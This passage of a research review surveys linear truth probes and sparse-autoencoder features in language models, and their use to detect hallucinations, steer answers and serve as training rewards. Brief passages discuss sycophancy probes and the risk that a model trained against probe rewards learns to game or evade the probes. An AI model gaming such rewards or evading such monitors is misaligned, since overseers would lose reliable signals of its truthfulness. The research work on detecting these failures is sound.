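For ordinary statements, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe trained only on these uses the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by an average of

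2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe tends to rank the false ones higher. A probe can therefore score below chance on negated statements even though the hidden states contain a direction that would classify them correctly.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions to Llama-3-8B's hidden states for ordinary and negated statements, leaving out one of six subjects each time. On the subject left out, the general direction t_G classified both kinds of statement accurately, while t_P got nearly all the negated ones wrong. t_G also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", which weren't in the training data. The researchers found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

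In its test on new subjects, *Truth is Universal* first subtracted the new subject's average hidden state, which someone checking a single claim wouldn't have. Its complete classifier, which has to find a cut-off that works across subjects, was 94% accurate on simple statements. The paper's conference slides report 93.8% accuracy on 52 scenarios that led a model to lie.

### Typos and translations

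A probe can fail on new wording because it learned the wrong direction, or because the hidden states no longer separate true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden states still separate the two by training new probes on each altered version of a dataset. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to follow the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*.

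They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. For OLMo, perplexity closely tracked how rare the phrases were in its public training data.

On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, a linear probe, a neural-network probe and P(True), which involves asking the model whether a statement is true, all reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three did worse as perplexity rose, meaning the wording was less familiar to the model. P(True) declined fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network. Asking the model therefore worked about as well as probing it on familiar wording but was less reliable on unfamiliar wording.

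The neural-network probe's AUC fell much more steeply in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than in the smaller versions, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size. On MMLU, a broad exam, the scores fell about as fast for questions the model had answered correctly as for the full set.

Negation did not worsen the neural-network probe's performance when the researchers trained it on negated statements. This supports Bürger and colleagues' view that the earlier failure came from how the probe was trained, not from missing information.

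Haller and colleagues conclude that truth signals depend on superficial resemblance to the training text. The translations don't fit this conclusion well, because they lowered the AUC more than the other changes did but didn't measurably raise perplexity. Heavy typos can also make a name unrecognisable, and a lower score would then be reasonable.

### Invented cities and medicines

A probe trained on true and false statements will usually label a new statement true or false even when the model has no basis for judging it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", labelled them "neither", and mixed them with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

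The researchers used conformal prediction to let ordinary probes abstain. This method uses labelled examples to work out which verdicts, true or false, are plausible for a given score. If both or none were plausible, the statement counted as "neither". The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. They also gave confident verdicts partway through a sentence, at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had made any claim.

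In some settings, these probes did worse than asking the model to choose among the three labels. When asked this way, though, models tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, sAwMIL, reads every token and combines separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". It outperformed the ordinary probes and transferred better between the three subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so the researchers conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood along a single axis.

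But the angle between the directions depends partly on the third group, the invented statements. The "true" classifier has to separate true statements from both false and invented ones, and the "false" classifier has to separate false statements from both true and invented ones. If the average hidden states of the three groups formed an equilateral triangle, the two directions would be 120° apart instead of 180°, even though a single direction would still separate true from false.

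The "neither" signal may also be a response to strange names. A model could represent that "Staakess" is an unfamiliar string without representing that it lacks the facts to judge the claim. The researchers suggest avoiding this problem by testing with real facts that emerged after a model's training.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes transfer across more varied claims in Llama-3.3-70B. Its five main datasets covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these had an AUC above 0.95 on new examples of the same kind and also worked well on the other four.

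The same probes did little better than guessing on two datasets about lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. One dataset tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then repeated the questions after a user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie.

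A switched answer isn't necessarily false, though. A model that was wrong at first may switch to the right answer, or a model may reasonably treat an expert's opinion as evidence. There is no reason to expect a probe for factual truth to flag either case.

In the other dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled true statements as lies and false ones as honest because the user now expected falsehoods. A probe that tracked literal truth would rank nearly every pair in reverse and score close to zero. The actual score of about 0.55 means that, under this instruction, the probes tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectations.

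Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on the four datasets other than ethics reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models. In the post-trained versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

### Separate, shared and combined directions

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training probes on single datasets had failed to find it. They propose that models contain a spectrum of truth directions, some of which work for all kinds of claim, some for several and some for only one.

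To look for both general and dataset-specific directions, they first extracted directions from all the datasets together. The best of these was between 85% and 100% accurate on each dataset. They then removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained a new probe on each dataset separately. Each probe still worked on its own dataset but was close to chance on the others.

A probe's failure on new kinds of claims is weak evidence against a general truth direction. A probe trained on one kind of claim can learn a mixture of general and specific directions, as in Bürger and colleagues' account of negation, and the specific part can cause errors on other claims.

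Comparing the weights of two probes can also mislead. The hidden states in Ying and colleagues' data have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100. Two probes can have very different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. The cosine of the angle between two probes' directions, the usual measure of their similarity, explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the test data vary explained 98%.

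The weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this second figure less surprising. If one probe classifies those data well, another whose scores closely match will too. The result explains why earlier comparisons of weights could be misleading, but not why only some probes' scores match.

Joint training has the opposite weakness, since it can succeed without any shared signal. Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks truth only for statements about cities, and another tracks it only for answers to flattering users. A probe that adds the two numbers would work on both, even though the model contains two separate signals. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. Their shared direction also can't represent literal truth, because it has to score true statements as lies when the model is pretending to be dishonest.

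Testing a jointly trained probe on datasets left out of its training gives better evidence. According to Ying and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks.

### Answers the model wrote itself

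Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in random wrong values, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. Some were absurd, such as the claim that zebras fly. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the study and then tried more realistic statements.

On the original statements, probes on Llama 2 7B were 83% accurate on subjects left out of training. Prompting a model to judge the statements gave only 54–56%. The probes' accuracy fell to 74% on a new set of false statements, which used wrong values that the model itself rated as likely. Training the probes on statements of this new kind raised it to 77%.

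In the hardest test, the models answered each trivia question ten times. The researchers kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time, and trained and tested the probes on that model's answers to them. Average accuracy was at most 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model. The probes had trained on the same kind of answers, so poor transfer from tidy statements can't explain the low accuracy.

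The selection makes the test unusually hard. It has the advantage of removing question difficulty as a clue, but it also leaves only facts that the model states inconsistently, so the result is weak evidence about facts that a model has learned firmly.

The cut-off can also cause part of a drop in accuracy. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written, a probe trained on the original statements was 64% accurate with a cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to about 0.89 increased accuracy to 73%, but finding that value required labelled examples of the new text.

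### INTRA and simply asking

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) compared 18 ways of checking claims on nine datasets, using three open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained nearly all the supervised methods on only one of the datasets, made from a model's answers to PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure subjects. The other eight datasets test how well these methods work on data unlike what they were trained on.

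Their own method, INTRA, takes a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a claim and uses a linear classifier to turn it into a probability. It does this at each middle layer and combines the results. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.1 8B on seven of the datasets, with GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, for comparison.

| Claims | Likelihood of the claim | Difference-of-means probe | INTRA | Asking Llama | Asking GPT-4.1 |
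|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA answers (training set) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Cities, from a template | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Companies, from templates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| From long texts on popular topics | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| From long texts on rare topics | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Real claims, checked by people | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
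| Real claims in 25 languages | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

A probe's success on lists of formulaic statements is weak evidence that it will work on real text. Each statement in Marks and Tegmark's cities dataset has the form "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", so the true version is usually the more likely one, and likelihood alone gives an AUC of 0.96. The difference-of-means probe was almost perfect on cities but barely better than guessing on claims from long texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have used such lists so often that they have, in effect, designed their methods around them.

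On new kinds of claim, the best probe, INTRA, had no consistent advantage over asking the same model. Excluding the dataset it was trained on, INTRA had an average AUC of 0.762 for Llama, compared with 0.749 for asking, but 0.711 for Ministral 8B, compared with 0.730 for asking. Averaged over all nine datasets and three models, INTRA's AUC was 0.733, compared with 0.720 for asking, but these averages include its training dataset.

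The comparison may also underrate asking the models for a verdict. They were prompted to give a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", which ranks claims more coarsely than a probability would, and the study didn't test P(True). The models also refused to judge many claims in languages other than English. INTRA's clearest advantage is speed, at about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.25 seconds for asking.

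Both approaches beat prompting in the older models that Servedio and colleagues tested, where prompting was barely better than guessing. Probes may therefore have had a large advantage in early studies largely because those models answered questions about truth so badly. This would fit with Villuri and colleagues' finding that the gap narrows in larger models.

Many of the real, multilingual claims may also depend on facts or context that the models lack, since GPT-4.1 had an AUC of only 0.63 on them. A probe's low score on these claims could mean that its direction doesn't transfer, or that the model never learned the facts. Testing the probe only on facts that the model can state in some other context, which is how WikiProfile establishes that a fact is encoded, would help to show which.

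## Experiments that use the internal signal to change output

Researchers test whether a model uses the signal that a probe reads by changing the signal and observing what the model writes. They also use the signal to stop or select outputs and to train the model.

If using the internal signal reduces a model's false statements, there are three possible reasons. The model may abstain more often, choose better among answers it already gives in some attempts, or recall answers it couldn't state before. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 70 incorrectly. If it declines to answer 50 of those 70, its false answers fall by 71%, but it still gives only 30 correct ones. Choosing better and recalling more both add correct answers, but choosing better can't help with a question the model never gets right.

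### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for signals that mark a name as known or unknown to the model. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b.

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and most of the weights *a* are zero for any given token. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to.

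The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories. One such feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

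Adding the "unknown" feature to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Altering the model's weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction made it decline far fewer questions. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

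The model's refusals therefore depend on this signal. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have reused a signal that arose during pretraining. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, which is a very large intervention, so blocking the direction is better evidence of what the signal normally does.

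The features also affect recall. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it.

However, a model can recognise a name without judging whether a claim about it is true. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering worked on this false claim too.

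### How a misfire produces a hallucination

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features promotes a refusal and is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

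When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty. But switching on the "unknown name" features didn't make it decline the question about Jordan. Most of the effects also required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

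The model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but hasn't stored the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active and partly suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

This resembles the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe, in which a wrong answer comes from a real association with the subject. A single case doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way. The intervention also replaced a false answer with a refusal rather than the name of a paper Karpathy wrote.

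### Pushing answers toward the truth

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful by changing their internal states as they wrote. They trained a probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. They then selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate and, at every token, added this vector to each head's output:

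α × σ × θ.

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α is the strength of the push, usually 15. Ravfogel and colleagues later used a similar difference of averages to steer Llama-3-8B after false sentences.

The table gives the results for LLaMA and two chat models built from it. "True and informative" is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column shows how often the model gave a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

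| Model | True | True and informative | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA 7B, with intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA 7B, with worked examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca, with intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, with intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

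The intervention doubled Alpaca's score for written answers but improved its ranking of given answers by only 4 points. If it had mainly helped the model tell true answers from false ones, the ranking should have improved more. It seems instead to have changed the kind of answer the model tends to write. On TruthfulQA, a greater tendency to contradict the question could raise the score even if the model recalled no more facts than before.

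Part of Vicuna's gain came from more evasive answers. Its share of informative answers, calculated by dividing its second score by its first, fell from 93% to 84%. Alpaca's share stayed near 98%, so evasive answers explain little of its improvement. For LLaMA, worked examples in the prompt did at least as well as the intervention.

The intervention also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. LLaMA's loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48 and Vicuna's from 2.63 to 3.36. Without further adjustment, the same directions slightly improved LLaMA's choices on three other tests, including TriviaQA, where its score rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. That test required the model to rank a true answer above a false one written by GPT-4, so the gain was in choosing between supplied answers.

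### Flagging false details during writing

A less intrusive use of the signal is to flag likely errors as the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag likely errors in names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. A probe scores each token, and each entity's score is the highest among its tokens.

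To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long texts written by the models. They counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found it wrong or couldn't verify it, so some true but obscure details may be mislabeled. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test, the procedure caught 81% of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

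The researchers trained ordinary linear probes and LoRA probes, which also add a small number of trainable weights to the language model itself. They compared both with three measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, samples ten continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how widely their meanings vary. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Text | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
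|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical texts | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long texts. The signal also carried over to the medical and maths test sets, which neither probe was trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the best uncertainty measure slightly outperformed the linear probe on trivia and maths. The trivia test was also easier than normal use because it included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

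The probes had an advantage over the uncertainty measures because they were trained on labelled errors. In a fairer comparison, the researchers asked each model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The models' answers had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. Fine-tuning the models to make this judgment improved the results only marginally.

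This result differs from that of Kapoor and colleagues, whose fine-tuned verdicts beat a probe. Their test used short answers, while these verdicts covered whole sentences from long texts, which may be harder to judge with a single "Yes" or "No". Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt or training set might have improved the verdicts. Still, because the model was also trained to give these verdicts, the result is some of the best evidence that claims can be judged more accurately from hidden states than from outputs.

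The linear probe adds almost no computation, since it reads hidden states that the model produces anyway. Labelling is the main expense, at about $0.70 per text, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long texts in the main training set. LoRA probes can also change the model's writing. Without a penalty for such changes, GPT-4.1 preferred replies from the altered Llama-3.1-8B to those from the original only 36% of the time. A suitable penalty removed this effect and barely reduced the AUC.

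Even the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught only 72% of hallucinated details in long factual texts while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. Such probes can also miss errors that combine real things incorrectly, such as crediting a real book to a real author who didn't write it.

### Checking claims with larger models

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested probes on models with up to 405 billion parameters. After the text is finished, GPT-4o-mini splits it into single claims, the tested model processes each claim, and a probe scores the hidden state at the claim's last token. The labels came from automatic checks against Wikipedia or web search results.

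The researchers trained the probes on texts about varied topics and tested them on biographies. The AUC rose from 0.726 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.758 for the 405-billion-parameter one, a small gain for a model 135 times as large. Obeso and colleagues reported higher scores, but their labels, claims and amount of training data were different.

The probes beat semantic entropy and a version of P(True) that showed the model alternative answers. They performed about as well as the strongest method, which combines agreement among samples with the model's stated confidence, while using up to 100 times less computation. For the largest models, the clearest advantage of probes is that they need less computation.

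A probe can work on the hidden states of a model that didn't write the text. On claims written by the 405-billion-parameter model, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.767, about the same as a probe on the larger model. Obeso and colleagues also found that moving a probe to another model's text usually changed its AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be recoverable from the text by any model with similar knowledge. This could include which topics are obscure and which kinds of detail models tend to invent.

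Using a second model as the reader removes most of the savings in compute, though. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which checks replies this way, reports that the probe takes less than half a millisecond and that running the second model accounts for nearly all the compute.

### The cost of abstaining

Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop a model mid-answer. If any token scored above a cut-off, they replaced the reply with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 27.9% to 50.4%, but reduced the share of questions it answered from 76.1% to 19.1%.

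Multiplying these figures gives the results per 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 21.2 | 54.9 | 23.9 |
| With the probe | 9.6 | 9.5 | 80.9 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Under the grading that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, the score would rise from −34 to about zero, which is what the model would score by declining every question.

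This kind of improvement is also possible without using hidden states. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to reply "I'm not sure" when the average log-probability of the tokens in their own answer was low, and to keep that answer otherwise.

Before this training, 44.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were wrong. Afterwards, it answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong. Assuming the original model answered every question, right answers fell from about 56 to 32 per 100 questions, and wrong ones from about 45 to 6. Training on labels that showed which answers were wrong gave similar results in all six models. The method can't catch wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

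As a control, Asaria and colleagues also trained models to give extra weight to answers on the hard questions instead of abstaining. Hallucination didn't fall, and they take this as evidence that the original gain came from better calibration, not memorisation. The control adds little, because the training and test questions were about different people or places, so memorised answers wouldn't have helped on the test.

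### Probes as a training reward

Probes can also replace an expensive judge during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own long answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels for the probes.

One probe finds each factual claim in the text, and another estimates the probability that it is hallucinated. If that probability is high enough, the software prompts the model in a separate context to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and to write a suitable response. Two more probes then score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward also depends on whether the response is clear and relevant.

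The reward probes run on the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing how its own hidden states represent a response. It could still learn to write text that the probes score too highly.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. At each flagged claim, it wrote 32 responses, took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, and used the probes to choose the best response. The reduction has three parts:

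| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in its first draft | 10 |
| Seeing corrections earlier in the text reduces later hallucinations | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve flagged claims | 13 |

Most of the reduction came from inserting responses into the text as the model wrote it. Only the rest remains if developers release the trained model without the monitoring system. The original model, with no new training, reached a total reduction of about 31% when the researchers gave it the same monitoring and inserted its responses.

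The trained model achieved this while making almost as many claims as the original. The original made 63.6 claims per answer, while the trained model made 63.4 without inserted responses and 59.1, or 7% fewer, with them. Most standard test scores barely changed, although accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated interventions made the text degenerate.

The reward probes seem to have stayed accurate after training. Gemini judged the responses they selected to be equally good whether the probes read the trained model's hidden states or the original's. The evidence for the monitoring probe is less direct. It had an AUC of 0.94 before training. Afterwards, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated, and it detected 56% of all hallucinations. Between these tests, the researchers changed both the hidden states and the method of locating claims, so the figures don't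 show whether the probe got worse. They also warn that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes.

Scoring responses with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also chose better responses than Gemma did when it rated them from 1 to 10, by nearly 15 points when there were 256 responses to choose from. That comparison probably understates the information in Gemma's outputs, because written ratings are coarse and Gemma wasn't trained to give them.

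Other researchers use hidden states when training models to reason. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct solutions whose hidden states resemble one another. It also cites earlier work in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model.

### Corrections and recall

Corrections are the best place to look for recall in these experiments, because a good correction replaces a false claim with a true one. Figures from Prasad and colleagues imply that, of every 100 hallucinations the trained model wrote, the monitor missed 44. The system retracted 20, corrected 12 and handled the other 24 badly. More than 60% of the successful responses therefore withdrew a claim without supplying the right answer.

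The 12 corrections show that the model could sometimes state a fact correctly after first getting it wrong, without a web search. But it had 32 attempts, and the probes helped to choose among them. It was also warned that its first answer was doubtful, so it could rule that answer out. The researchers didn't test whether 32 fresh attempts at the original question would have included the right answer. If they would have, the probes helped to select an answer the model could already produce without the warning.

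The same limit applies to the experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers. If the model had never generated a right answer, the probe could pick one only when the researchers supplied it.

These experiments therefore give strong evidence that an internal truth signal can help a model abstain, and more modest evidence that it can help a model choose better answers. None of them shows that the signal can make a model state a fact that it otherwise never produces in repeated attempts. A direct test would check whether steering or training with a probe makes the model state facts that the probe ranks correctly but the model never generates, such as "Volvo Buses" for the B58.
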